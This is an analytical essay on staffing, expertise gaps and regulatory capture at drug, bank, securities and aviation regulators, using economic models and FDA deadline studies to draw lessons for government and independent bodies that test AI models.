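# Staffing gaps between builders and overseers, and what they predict about AI oversight

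## The overseers, the firms they check, and three kinds of staffing gap

Governments employ people to check products and firms that could seriously harm the public, such as new medicines, banks, aircraft and, since 2023, advanced AI models. Some companies also employ people to check their colleagues' work. A builder is a firm, or a team within a firm, that makes a product. An overseer is a person or body that checks the product or the builder's conduct. Builders usually have more staff than their overseers and pay higher salaries, and people loosely call this difference a staffing gap. The phrase covers three conditions, and an agency can have any one of them without the others.

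The simplest gap is a shortage of overseers. An agency may have competent, independent inspectors and still reach only a fraction of the firms on its list. Analysts usually express this shortage as a staffing ratio, which is the number of overseers divided by some measure of what they oversee.

An expertise gap is a difference in technical skill and knowledge of the product. A large agency can have a wide one, since a hundred generalists may all miss a flaw that one engineer who has built such systems would spot. Hiring more generalists would improve the staffing ratio without narrowing the expertise gap.

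The revolving door is the movement of staff, in either direction, between overseers and the firms they oversee. An inspector who hopes to work for a bank may go easy on it, or may try to impress it with rigour; economists have argued for both. People who use the phrase fear regulatory capture, where oversight consistently serves the industry at the public's expense.

Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has a chief technology officer who used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, one of the companies whose models governments most want to test. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Hiring people with this experience is about the fastest way to narrow an expertise gap, but it relies on the revolving door.

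### Drugs, finance and aviation

In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. According to the FDA's *Development & Approval Process*, the company, not the agency, tests the drug and submits the evidence. A team of FDA physicians, statisticians, chemists, pharmacologists and other scientists then judges whether the drug's benefits outweigh its known risks. According to the FDA's *Step 4*, the team first decides whether the application is complete, and can refuse to review it if not. Each reviewer then evaluates the part that matches his or her discipline, and a supervisor in that discipline reviews the result. Inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated, manipulated or withheld data. The team makes a recommendation and a senior official decides. The FDA aims to act within ten months on a standard application and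 within six on a priority one. The default rule is what happens when an overseer does not finish in time. Under the FDA's default rule, the drug waits, so a shortage of reviewers first causes delay.

Bank supervisors check firms that are already open for business. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Bank Regulation* (2018) describes a cycle in which examiners examine each bank fully on site about once every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks in good condition. They rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. When they find a deficiency, they tell the bank's managers and directors in confidence what to change, and for serious ones they may lower the rating or take enforcement action, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments*. The largest firms have their own supervisory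 teams. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) reports that each such team at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had the equivalent of 8 to 21 people in 2014, plus specialists in credit, liquidity and other risks. Staff normally leave a team within five years, partly so that they do not come to share the bank's view. In practice, team heads had moved on after 2.3 years on average, which is a short time to learn how a global bank works.

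The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US securities markets, has far fewer staff for each firm it oversees. It is responsible for about 40,000 entities, including 15,900 investment advisers and 3,200 broker-dealers, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *The Inspector General's Statement on the SEC's Management and Performance Challenges* (2025). Its examiners choose which firms to visit by estimated risk. In fiscal 2023 they examined 2,362 advisers, about 15 percent of the total, according to *SEC*, a trade-press article in Private Funds CFO. At that rate, an average adviser would be examined once every six or seven years. A staffing ratio can fall even when nobody leaves, because the industry can grow. The same article reports that over five years the number of advisers had grown by more than 2,300 and the assets they managed by about $30 trillion. In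 fiscal 2025 the SEC also lost staff to attrition, at a rate the Office of Inspector General put at 17.8 percent, more than five times the year before.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) document *How it Works* (2026) divides aircraft approval into seven phases. The maker applies, and the agency decides which rules the design must meet. The two sides then agree on a plan of tests and analyses to show that the design meets them. After the FAA has audited the factory, inspected prototypes and overseen flight tests, it issues a type certificate, which approves the design, and then a production certificate, which approves manufacture. As with drugs, the product must wait for the agency's approval. The FAA has more than 1,300 engineers, scientists, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists for this work, and they also monitor aircraft already in service.

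But the maker's own employees do much of the checking. US law lets the FAA delegate examination, testing and inspection to qualified private persons. According to the FAA's *Delegated Organizations*, the agency can grant this authority to whole companies, each supervised by a team of FAA engineers and inspectors. The company sets up a separate unit that reports to the FAA and in effect acts as its agent. For a new aircraft type, the unit may review design data, find that the design complies and draft the paperwork, but the FAA must assess that work and agree with it before issuing the certificate, according to the law firm Adams and Reese's *Organization Designation Authorization*. This arrangement, called delegated oversight, began as a response to a staffing gap. According to the FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005), the aircraft industry was growing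 fast in the 1950s, and the FAA's predecessor gave makers of small aeroplanes, engines and propellers certification duties to supplement its own limited resources.

The extent of delegation is disputed. An old AVweb news item, *FAA Doesn't Do Most Aircraft Certification Work*, cited a report by Congress's audit office that put the makers' share of certification work above 90 percent. The FAA responds to such criticism by saying that it has never let companies "police themselves or self-certify their aircraft". The two statements are compatible, because an agency can keep final approval while other people do most of the work leading up to it. In 2022 the FAA began to require companies with delegated powers to investigate every allegation that managers had interfered with the employees who do this work, and to report the results. The need for such a rule suggests that being paid by the builder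 sometimes conflicts with an employee's duty to the regulator. Scrutiny of the arrangement increased sharply after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019.

### The bodies that check AI

The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation inside the UK government. It tests leading models before and after release, informs policymakers about emerging risks and works with developers on safeguards. It has no power to force a company to hand over a model.

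Its American counterpart is part of the Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Commerce Secretary re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to NIST, its parent agency. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, a name that follows the federal change of vocabulary described in TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers, evaluates models for risks such as cyberattack and biological weapons, and serves as the industry's main point of contact in government. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that it also has a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier models before deployment.

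The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest formal powers of these bodies. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and access to models, require corrective measures, seek a model's withdrawal from the market in serious cases, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues.

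Safety teams inside AI companies test their employer's models for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, and work on ways to correct what they find. They know the product better than any outsider. Like the delegated units at aircraft makers, they are paid by the builder, but unlike those units, they do not act on a regulator's behalf.

Outside evaluators are non-government organisations, such as the non-profit METR, that test models or review a developer's safety claims. They generally depend on the developer for access to the model and information about how it works.

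### One staff, several ratios

Whether these bodies seem to have enough people depends on whether we count overseers per firm or per industry employee. Suppose an agency has 50 overseers for 10 firms, which together employ 20,000 people. It has five overseers per firm, which looks ample, but only one for every 400 industry employees, which looks like far too few. If the ten firms merge into five, the first ratio doubles to ten per firm, although the agency has hired nobody and has just as much to check.

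Real industries can be more lopsided than this. At the end of 2025, the Federal Reserve supervised 3,316 community banking organisations with combined assets of $3.1 trillion, and eight giant banks with $16.7 trillion. Dividing the same 50 overseers between the two groups by number of institutions would give the eight giant banks about an eighth of one person in total, while dividing them by assets would give those banks 42 people.

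The best denominator for a staffing ratio tracks whatever makes the overseers' work grow. For drug reviewers, that is mainly the number of applications, weighted by difficulty. For bank examiners, it is closer to the banks' size and complexity. A builder's total headcount is a rougher guide because it includes sales and catering staff, but it indicates how much new material the builder can produce for overseers to read. For AI developers, one could count firms, models, technical staff or spending on computing, and advocates on either side could find a ratio that supports their case.

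The number of overseers in the ratio needs the same care. The New York Fed had about 675 supervision staff at the end of 2014, but Eisenbach and colleagues found only the equivalent of 137 on the teams dedicated to the largest firms, with another 104 risk specialists assigned to those firms. In aviation, the number depends on whether it includes the manufacturer's employees who do the FAA's checks. Including them improves the ratio a great deal, but it counts people on the builder's payroll as overseers.

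### How to tell good oversight from bad

A low staffing ratio matters only if it makes oversight worse, and checking that requires a measure of oversight quality. Researchers and auditors mostly use four measures: how fast overseers work, how many problems they find, what penalties they impose, and how much harm happens later.

Speed is the easiest measure to record and to misread. It matters because patients suffer when a good drug arrives late. But a reviewer who approved every application the day it arrived would have a perfect record for speed and protect nobody. Review times might fall because of extra staff, better tools, simpler applications or less careful reading, and the dates alone don't show which. The importance of speed also depends on the default rule. If a product must wait for approval, a slow review delays good products but can still stop harmful ones. If the product goes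 ahead regardless, a thorough report that arrives a month after release has missed the best chance to prevent harm. Oversight must then be fast to be useful, but speed still isn't evidence that it is useful.

Counts of completed work have a similar weakness, because an agency under pressure to raise its totals can examine more small, simple firms. In 2024 the SEC Office of Inspector General reviewed how the agency planned its broker-dealer examinations and found that the planning metrics focused too much on numerical targets, which may have drawn examiners away from the riskiest firms.

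The number of problems found seems a better measure, but it is the product of two unknowns, the number of problems that exist and the share the overseer catches. Sixty findings could come from a firm with 100 defects and an inspector who catches most of them, or from a firm with 600 and an inspector who catches one in ten. In the Federal Reserve's figures for the end of 2025, the eight giant banks had 121 outstanding supervisory findings, about 15 each, while community banks had 1,007, or roughly one for every three banks. The giant banks look about fifty times worse per institution, but the community banks look some 45 times worse per dollar of assets. Since supervisors examine the giant banks continuously and the small banks every year or so, part of the difference must reflect where the examiners were looking.

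Overseers also change their definitions. In January 2026 the Federal Reserve revised its criteria for calling a large bank "well-managed", and the share of banks with that label rose within the month. In February it began reviewing outstanding findings, to close or downgrade those that did not fit its updated standards. A researcher who saw only the totals could mistake either change for an improvement in the banks.

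Penalties depend on what firms did, what the law allows and how willing the overseer is to impose them. A decline in fines may mean that firms have begun to comply or that the overseer has become more reluctant to punish them. Because the EU AI Office prefers dialogue, an absence of fines in its first months of enforcement would be weak evidence of either.

Later harm, such as drug withdrawals, bank failures and crashes, is the most important measure because oversight exists to prevent it. Such harm is slow to appear, and in aviation it is rare. After the 2025 departures, SEC officials told their Office of Inspector General that the agency could still do its job, but conceded that the effects of lost skills might not show at once. Comparing staffing with later harm can also mislead. Sensible agencies send more people to the firms that worry them most, so heavy staffing and later trouble may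 go together even where the extra staff did good. Researchers therefore look for natural experiments, in which staffing or attention changed for reasons unrelated to how risky the firms were.

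## What economic models predict about understaffed and underpaid overseers

Natural experiments show what happened after an agency gained or lost staff, but they are hard to interpret without some idea of what to expect. In economists' simplest model, a firm complies when the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain from breaking the rules.

Suppose an agency oversees 1,000 firms and has 10 reviewers, who can each examine 20 firms a year, so they cover 20 percent of firms. If cutting corners saves a firm $1 million and an examination always exposes it, the penalty must exceed $5 million to deter it. With 5 reviewers, coverage falls to 10 percent and the penalty must exceed $10 million. Losing a reviewer raises the necessary penalty more when staff are already scarce. Going from 10 reviewers to 9 raises it by about half a million dollars, while going from 2 to 1 raises it from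 $25 million to $50 million.

Real examinations miss some violations. If the ten reviewers overlook half the violations in the work they examine, the chance of detection is 10 percent, the same as if half the reviewers had left. If their superiors then pursue only half of what they find, the chance of a penalty is 5 percent, and the penalty must exceed $20 million to deter violations. The effects of staff shortages, expertise gaps and reluctance to act therefore multiply, and an agency that doubles its staff gains nothing if the new recruits halve the average catch rate.

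A government with few inspectors could compensate by raising fines. A 1 percent chance of a $100 million fine has the same expected cost to an offender as a 20 percent chance of a $5 million one, and it requires far fewer inspectors. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) formalized this trade-off, and *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell 2005) worked through its consequences. If staffing is fixed, the ideal fine is the harm divided by the chance of detection, so a violation that does $3 million of damage and has a 20 percent chance of being detected calls for a fine of $15 million. If a government can choose both staffing and fines, and offenders don't mind risk, it should set the fine as high as offenders can pay and spend less on inspectors. It should also tolerate some violations, because the last few it could prevent do barely more harm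 than good and inspectors cost money. A low staffing ratio may therefore be a sensible choice under this model.

The argument depends on how large a fine firms can pay. If the firms in the example can pay at most $8 million, ten reviewers are enough to make them comply and five are not. The law may also cap fines below what a firm can pay. The EU AI Office can fine a large developer at most 3 percent of turnover, so with a 20 percent chance of detection, the fine alone deters only violations worth less than 0.6 percent of turnover. Polinsky and Shavell add that very high penalties may make juries less willing to convict and offenders more careful to hide. They also mention that a small staff can deter more firms by concentrating its examinations. With the $8 million limit, five reviewers who spread 100 examinations over all 1,000 firms deter none of them. If the reviewers announce that they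 will examine only firms on a list of 700, the expected penalty for those firms rises to $1.14 million, which is enough to make them comply, but the other 300 remain undeterred.

### When the overseer runs out of time

Penalties come after the fact, but some overseers can stop a product beforehand. What a staff shortage does then depends on the default rule.

Suppose an agency receives 200 applications a year and has ten reviewers who can each handle 20. If five leave, the rest can review only 100. Where products must wait for approval, the backlog reaches 100 after one year and 200 after two, when a new applicant can expect to wait two years. Approved products are as safe as before, provided the reviewers are just as careful. Where products go ahead unless someone stops them, 100 a year reach the public unexamined. If 5 percent of those have a dangerous flaw that a review would have caught,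 that is five dangerous products a year, and it may take years for anyone to connect them with the departures.

A deadline can make understaffing lead to missed harm again instead of delay. If the five remaining reviewers must decide every application within a year, each has 40 to handle and half as much time for each one as before. They can reject applications they haven't had time to understand, which the applicants will resent, or approve them after a less thorough review. If they approve them, some of the flaws that a slower review would have caught will get through, even though approval is still formally required. Researchers have looked for this pattern in drug reviews with deadlines.

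The default rule also affects which companies want the shortage fixed. A company waiting for approval loses money during the delay, so it has a reason to support a larger budget for its overseer. Companies that can launch without approval have no such reason and may prefer the overseer to stay small. AI developers in Britain are in this second group, since the AI Security Institute cannot block a model's release.

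### Hidden information and capture

The models so far have assumed that overseers are honest. George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in 1971 that industries acquire regulation and that it is "designed and operated primarily for" their benefit. His reasoning starts with who has enough at stake to organise. Suppose a rule would cost ten firms $10 million each and save 100 million people $2 each. The public would gain twice what the firms would lose, but hardly anybody would write a letter over $2, while each firm would hire a lobbyist to avoid losing $10 million.

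Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, asked what an industry can buy from an agency. In their model, a monopoly has either low or high costs, and only the firm knows which. Congress covers the firm's costs and sets its reward. A low-cost firm would like to pass for a high-cost one, because it could then meet an easy target with little effort and keep the difference. Congress lacks the time and expertise to check, so it relies on an agency. The agency's budget determines how likely it is to learn the firm's true costs. If it learns them, it can show Congress proof or claim that it found nothing. It cannot forge evidence, so the firm can only pay it to withhold what it found.

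Congress can prevent capture by outbidding the firm for the agency's honesty. Suppose silence is worth $10 million to the firm, and that the firm must spend $2 to give officials something they value at $1, because bribes are risky and favours are a clumsy substitute. The firm can then offer officials at most $5 million worth of benefits, so Congress must make an honest report worth at least $5 million more to the agency than silence. In general, the reward must be at least Φ/(1+λ), where Φ is the value of silence to the firm and λ is the firm's extra cost of passing a dollar's worth of benefit to the agency. Because these rewards are expensive, Congress also tries to reduce Φ by giving high-cost firms weaker incentives to save money, which makes it less profitable for a low-cost firm to pose as one. The threat of capture therefore costs the public money even if no official takes a favour.

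Laffont and Tirole think that cash bribes are uncommon and that the hope of a later job with the firm or its lawyers is more pervasive. They also list friendships, donations to the politicians who oversee the agency, and an industry's willingness not to criticise the agency in public.

In their model, a flat raise does not change an official's choice between reporting evidence and staying silent, because the official keeps the raise either way. Higher salaries help prevent capture only if officials who suppress evidence risk losing their jobs. A larger investigation budget turns up more evidence, but that also means more evidence worth suppressing.

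Regulatory capture is harder to establish than to allege. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) object to Stigler's advice that researchers should infer a regulation's purpose from its effects. Almost any rule benefits some firms, so a researcher who looks for winners will find them. One often-cited piece of evidence is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new railroad commission, because it would come to share the railroads' view as it aged. Carpenter and Moss note that this was an interested party's prediction, not proof that the commission did so. They would call an agency captured only if someone can say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this shift and helped cause it. They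 also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off if the regulation were removed or completely replaced, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the regulation's benefits without eliminating them. Stigler's followers often recommended deregulation, which makes sense only for strong capture.

### Overseers who cannot keep up

An overseer can end up serving the industry without wanting anything from it. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes how this happens when the US Environmental Protection Agency writes pollution rules. The law requires the agency to consider everything that anyone submits, however long. Companies with large legal and technical staffs send comments, memoranda, studies and petitions throughout the process. Environmental groups, which might have pointed out errors and irrelevant material,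 lack the resources to read it all, so they drop out. The agency's staff then face only one well-informed side, which is also the side most likely to sue.

Wagner calls the result information capture, and argues that it works even on officials determined to resist industry. It can also happen when nobody is trying to overwhelm them. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires intent, so it excludes the accidental version, but the resulting rules may be much the same. Hiring more reviewers may not be enough to prevent information capture. If producing another thousand pages costs a company less than reading them costs an agency, the agency will still be behind after doubling its staff.

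Hakenes and Schnabel, in *Regulatory Capture by Sophistication*, model banks that look for arguments against tighter rules. Weak banks, which most need the rules, have more trouble finding good arguments. But a sophisticated bank can easily produce an argument that its regulator does not understand, and a regulator who cares about looking competent will not admit it. So the regulator lets even a weak bank avoid the tighter rules. If this is right, we cannot measure an expertise gap by asking overseers whether they have one.

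After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, governments had to decide what to do about regulators who had failed to keep up with banks. *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture* (McCarty, 2013) describes three camps. One wanted to break up the big banks or restrict what they could do, another wanted the government to keep out, and a third wanted to strengthen the agencies without changing the industry's structure. The third camp largely prevailed in the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US reform law. Its approach rests on the hope that an agency can acquire the expertise it lacks.

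McCarty's later model, in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017), gives reasons to doubt that hope. In it, the firm holds most of the knowledge about what different policies would do, and the agency can learn only by watching the firm try to regulate itself. The more complex the subject, the closer the outcome is to what the firm prefers. The firm also puts less effort into regulating itself when the agency's aims differ from its own, because it fears that the agency will use the results against it. An AI developer might likewise run fewer safety tests if it expected each new test to become a legal requirement. An agency that can run its own experiments or hire people from the firm is in a better position than the model assumes. For agencies that can't, the first camp's remedy looks more attractive, and Weber's *Structural Regulation as Antidote to Complexity Capture*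 (2012) makes that case for finance.

### The pull of industry jobs

In a 2014 model of the labour market for bankers and regulators, the economists Philip Bond and Vincent Glode let people of differing ability choose between the two jobs. Some accept less money to work in regulation because they like public service or learn from the work. Banks tie pay more closely to performance, so the most able people gain the most by moving to one. For example, an agency might pay all its examiners $150,000, while banks would pay an average examiner $160,000 and an excellent one $400,000. A sense of public duty might keep the average examiner, but it would have to be very strong to keep the excellent one. In the model, the best young regulators learn the trade and leave for banks in mid-career. During booms, banks draw away more of the ablest people and misconduct increases, so the agency loses its best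 regulators when it most needs them, even though none of them is corrupt.

Yeon-Koo Che argued in 1995 that the prospect of a later job in industry can make officials work harder, despite the fear that they will go easy on a future employer. Through this "schooling effect," an ambitious official will monitor a firm closely if doing so teaches skills that industry will pay for. Che also showed that tolerating some collusion can be worthwhile, since an official who hopes to profit from what an investigation turns up has a reason to investigate. Officials then discover more, but the public loses some of what they discover, so it benefits only if they would otherwise have been idle.

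David Salant, also in 1995, defended the revolving door on grounds that have little to do with skill. Once a utility has built a power station, it cannot undo the investment, so a regulator can force prices down. A utility that foresees this won't build. Regulators who hope for a job in the industry have a reason to let it earn a fair return, so the utility can invest with more confidence. The public gains here because the regulator is friendlier to the firm. That may be valuable where the danger is too little investment, but not where it is an unsafe product.

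Officials who hope to move to industry will learn what employers there hire for. Bank examiners will study trading risk if banks hire for that knowledge, but they will build contacts or learn how to get a weak application past a former colleague if banks hire for that instead. An official who plans to sell knowledge of the rules also has some reason to prefer complicated rules.

### Predictions that data can test

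The deterrence condition implies that adding inspectors should reduce violations, but unevenly. In the example with a $1 million gain, if the maximum fine were also $1 million, even 40 reviewers covering 80 percent of firms would deter no one. Near the threshold, one or two more reviewers could change the behaviour of the whole industry. If a study finds that hiring had no effect, the reason may therefore be that the agency's penalties are too small. Hiring could raise or lower the number of violations found. Wagner's and McCarty's arguments suggest that as products become more complex, adding inspectors will help less and access to the firm's knowledge will matter more.

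Staff cuts should lead to longer queues or later harm, depending on what happens by default when overseers haven't made a decision. If deadlines make reviewers less careful, decisions should cluster just before the deadline, and products approved then should go wrong more often than others.

Pay and career records can help distinguish between the accounts of the revolving door. If capture dominates, officials should be lenient towards the firms that later hire them, especially in the months before they leave, and a ban on such moves should make enforcement stricter. If schooling dominates, officials who move to industry should have been among the tougher and more skilled enforcers, and a ban should make officials less diligent and recruits harder to find. Bond and Glode's model implies that departures of able staff should rise in booms and that higher pay should slow them. Evidence for one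 effect doesn't rule out the others, because an agency can lose its best people to industry while those who remain are lenient towards future employers.

Overload and capture are harder to tell apart, since both can produce an agency that rarely says no to a large firm. An overloaded agency should be most lenient when the files are longest and the products most complex, while a captured agency should be most lenient toward firms that can offer jobs and favours. These are often the same firms. A sudden change in staffing can help separate the two explanations, because it alters the time available for each file without altering what the firm can offer. If leniency falls when reviewers get more time, overload was at least part of the cause.

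## Staff numbers and results over decades at drug and financial regulators

Drug companies and patients' groups complained for years that the FDA took too long to approve new medicines. In 1987 the median approval took 29 months, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review article for emergency physicians. The delays cost the companies so much that in 1992 they accepted a law that made them pay for more reviewers.

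The Prescription Drug User Fee Act introduced user fees, which regulated firms pay to fund the regulator's staff. In return, the FDA promised to decide on 90 percent of applications within 12 months for a standard drug and six for a priority one. In 1997 Congress shortened the standard deadline to 10 months. The FDA can meet a deadline by either approving or rejecting a drug. No law forces it to be on time, but Congress has to renew the fees every five years and has tied renewal to the agency's record on deadlines, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. If the FDA kept missing deadlines, it would risk losing the money that pays its reviewers.

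### More reviewers and faster reviews

The FDA's average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. Olson, in *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?*, put the gain in speed at 50 percent and noted that many people wondered how a change in who paid for reviews could have had such a large effect.

Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) argued that the money sped up reviews by paying for more staff. They studied approval times for 843 new drug applications submitted between 1977 and 2000, and found that reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 people the FDA added. The amount of money for staff seemed to matter much more than whether it came from taxpayers or from companies. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to fund AI oversight with fees on developers, at least as far as speed goes.

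The estimate of 3.3 months saved per hundred staff cannot hold at every level of staffing. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. At that rate, the growth would have taken almost 45 months off a review, but the average review in 1991 lasted only 33 months. The first extra reviewers presumably clear a backlog, which leaves less waiting time for later hires to remove. Reviews also do not slow down as soon as people leave. The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* reports that reviews took about as long as usual that year despite heavy staff losses.

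A bigger difficulty is that the same law introduced the extra staff and the deadlines, so either could explain the faster reviews. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) helps to separate them, using data on 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. It estimates the chance that the agency would approve a pending drug in any given month, allowing for the deadlines, the year of submission and the company. The estimates imply that this chance was roughly 10 percent higher for every 100 extra people at the drug centre. So staffing probably sped up reviews independently of the deadlines, although much else changed at the FDA over half a century.

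These findings all concern speed. The 2003 study did not follow the drugs after approval, so it cannot show whether the extra reviewers caught more of the dangerous drugs or just reached the same decisions sooner. The share of reviewed drugs that the FDA approved rose from 60 percent in the early 1990s to 80 percent by 2000. Reviewers may have become more lenient, or companies may have learned to submit better applications.

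### Approvals just before the deadline

Drug approvals bunch up just before deadlines, as theory predicts. Before the fee law, a priority drug was less likely to win approval in its sixth month of review than in its fourth or eighth. Under the six-month deadline, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, and nearly twelve times as likely as in the eighth. Approvals of standard drugs bunched in month 12 when that was the deadline, then in month 10 after Congress moved the deadline there. This pattern is hard to explain by anything other than the deadline.

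It is much harder to tell whether those drugs were less safe. In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved earlier or later. The near-deadline drugs were three times as likely to leave the market for safety reasons, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?*, and two to seven times as likely to receive a "black box" warning, the most severe kind on a US drug label. They had not looked riskier beforehand. For example, they were no more likely than the other drugs to be the first of their kind.

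The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the agency's drug centre, added that it approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Carpenter admitted to mistakes, including four or five missing black-box warnings, but said the FDA had missed plenty as well. He then reran the analysis with corrected data and found that 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near their deadlines had a severe safety problem, compared with 5 percent of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The original figures were 14 and 3 percent.

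These percentages rest on few cases, about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. If further checking had cleared four of the 13 and found four more among the others, the gap would have shrunk to 10 percent against 7. Throckmorton's remark is also hard to reconcile with a data set that puts only 88 of 314 drugs near a deadline. The two sides may have counted from different deadlines, since an application that the FDA sends back gets a new target date when it is resubmitted. If so, many of the "other" drugs had been through an extra round of review, which might explain their better record more than the lack of time pressure does.

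In their 2012 study, Carpenter and colleagues repeated the test on 337 drugs, adjusting for the disease each drug treats, its novelty, its priority status and the company's experience. Drugs approved near the deadline had a little over three times the odds of a later black-box warning and almost seven times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The second figure is very imprecise because withdrawals are so rare, and its margin of error runs from about 1.5 to 32. They also matched near-deadline drugs with similar ones approved at other times, but acknowledged that no such method can rule out unrecorded differences.

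They suspected that the problems arose in the last weeks of a review, when FDA staff settle the wording of the label and consult outside advisers. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, reviewers had complained of rushing to finish labels. That would fit the black-box result, since a more careful label could often have included the warning that the FDA adds later. The evidence on outside advice was weaker. Near-deadline drugs seemed less likely to have gone before an advisory committee, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of two models.

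Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist who had also written to the journal in 2008, disagreed. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 analysis left out obvious confounding variables and contained several clear errors. When they cleaned the data and added the variables, the relationship between time limits and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. With so few withdrawals and warnings to work from, reasonable choices about the data can lead to different answers.

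Evidence from drug regulators around the world makes it more believable that rushed approvals cause harm. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that these regulators approve unusually many drugs in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020) reports that about 20 percent of approvals come in the December surges, whereas an even spread would put about 8 percent in the whole month. Drugs approved in these surges later had more reports of hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths. The calendar has little to do with how dangerous a drug is, so this is a cleaner comparison than the American one, though regulators might still choose which files to finish before Christmas. No fee depends on these informal deadlines, so people seem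 to hurry even when no money is at stake.

Carpenter concluded that Congress should rely less on deadlines and more on "stable growth in FDA resources", according to Harvard Gazette's *FDA deadlines may compromise drug safety by rushing approvals*. This is sensible, but his studies did not test it. The 2012 analysis accounted for staffing when estimating how fast the FDA approved drugs, but not when estimating how safe those drugs were. We therefore don't know whether drugs approved near the deadline were safer in years when the FDA had more reviewers.

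The deadlines may soon loosen. The current fee law expires in September 2027, and the FDA's proposal for the next five years would let the agency extend a target date once, at its own discretion, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). RAPS's *PDUFA VIII* reports that the agency and the industry also agreed in the negotiations to reserve certain fee money for hiring and keeping drug reviewers.

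### Fees and standards of evidence

A reviewer with plenty of time can still approve a drug on weak evidence if the rules permit it. *FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983-2018* (Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim, 2020) traces how those rules and the FDA's funding changed together. Fee income rose from about $30 million in 1993 to $908 million in 2018, when it covered 80 percent of the salaries for drug review, according to Advisory Board's *FDA is approving drugs faster than ever*. Over roughly the same period, the share of approvals based on at least two pivotal trials (the main trials meant to show that a drug works) fell from nearly 81 percent to about 53 percent. Darrow worried that the FDA had come to see the industry, rather than the patient, as its primary client.

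The fees may have contributed to the decline, but there are other explanations. Congress and the FDA created quicker routes to approval. RAPS's *Do FDA's Reforms Need Reforming?* reports that the share of approved drugs that used at least one of these routes rose from 48 percent in 1986–1996 to 64 percent in 2008–2018. One route lets the agency approve a drug that improves a measure reasonably likely to predict a benefit, before anyone has shown the benefit itself. The share of drugs approved under a law for rare diseases also rose, from 18 to 41 percent, and there may be too few patients with a rare disease to fill two large trials. Even Wolfe (2014), a longtime critic of the FDA at the advocacy group Public Citizen, thought the effects went beyond the industry's money to the many changes in law and attitude that came with it.

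The biggest companies got faster drug approvals, as might be expected if companies' money had captured the FDA. Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004), in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, studied 766 drugs that companies submitted between 1979 and 2000. They attributed most of the advantage to reviewers knowing the large firms from earlier applications and to the FDA favouring the first drugs for a disease, whoever made them. That is some evidence against capture, though a reviewer who knows a company well may also be less inclined to question it.

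Faster reviews also helped patients less than might be expected, because the total time from the start of human trials to approval stayed at about eight years. The stages before review must have grown longer.

### Supervisors and the financial crisis

Finance looks like a counterexample to the idea that more overseers produce better results. *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), a speech by two Bank of England officials, describes how the number of supervisors grew. Until the late 1970s, about 30 people at the Bank supervised Britain's banks informally. Fewer than 80 people did this work in 1979, when the Bank became legally responsible for it. The number of UK financial supervisors then rose almost forty-fold, while employment in finance barely rose. Britain had one supervisor for roughly every 11,000 finance workers in 1980 and one for every 300 in 2011. The crisis of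 2007–2009 still happened, and according to the speech, no regulator foresaw it.

The 2011 figure comes from after the crisis, so it may overstate how many supervisors Britain had when the trouble began. By the speech's count, the main US agencies had about 4,500 staff in 1935, or one for every three banks, and about 18,500 by 2012, or three for every bank. The ratio rose ninefold, but the number of staff only quadrupled. The rest of the increase came from a fall in the number of banks, from about 13,500 to a little over 6,000, and the remaining banks were not simpler to supervise. Both staff totals include the SEC, much of whose work has nothing to do with banks.

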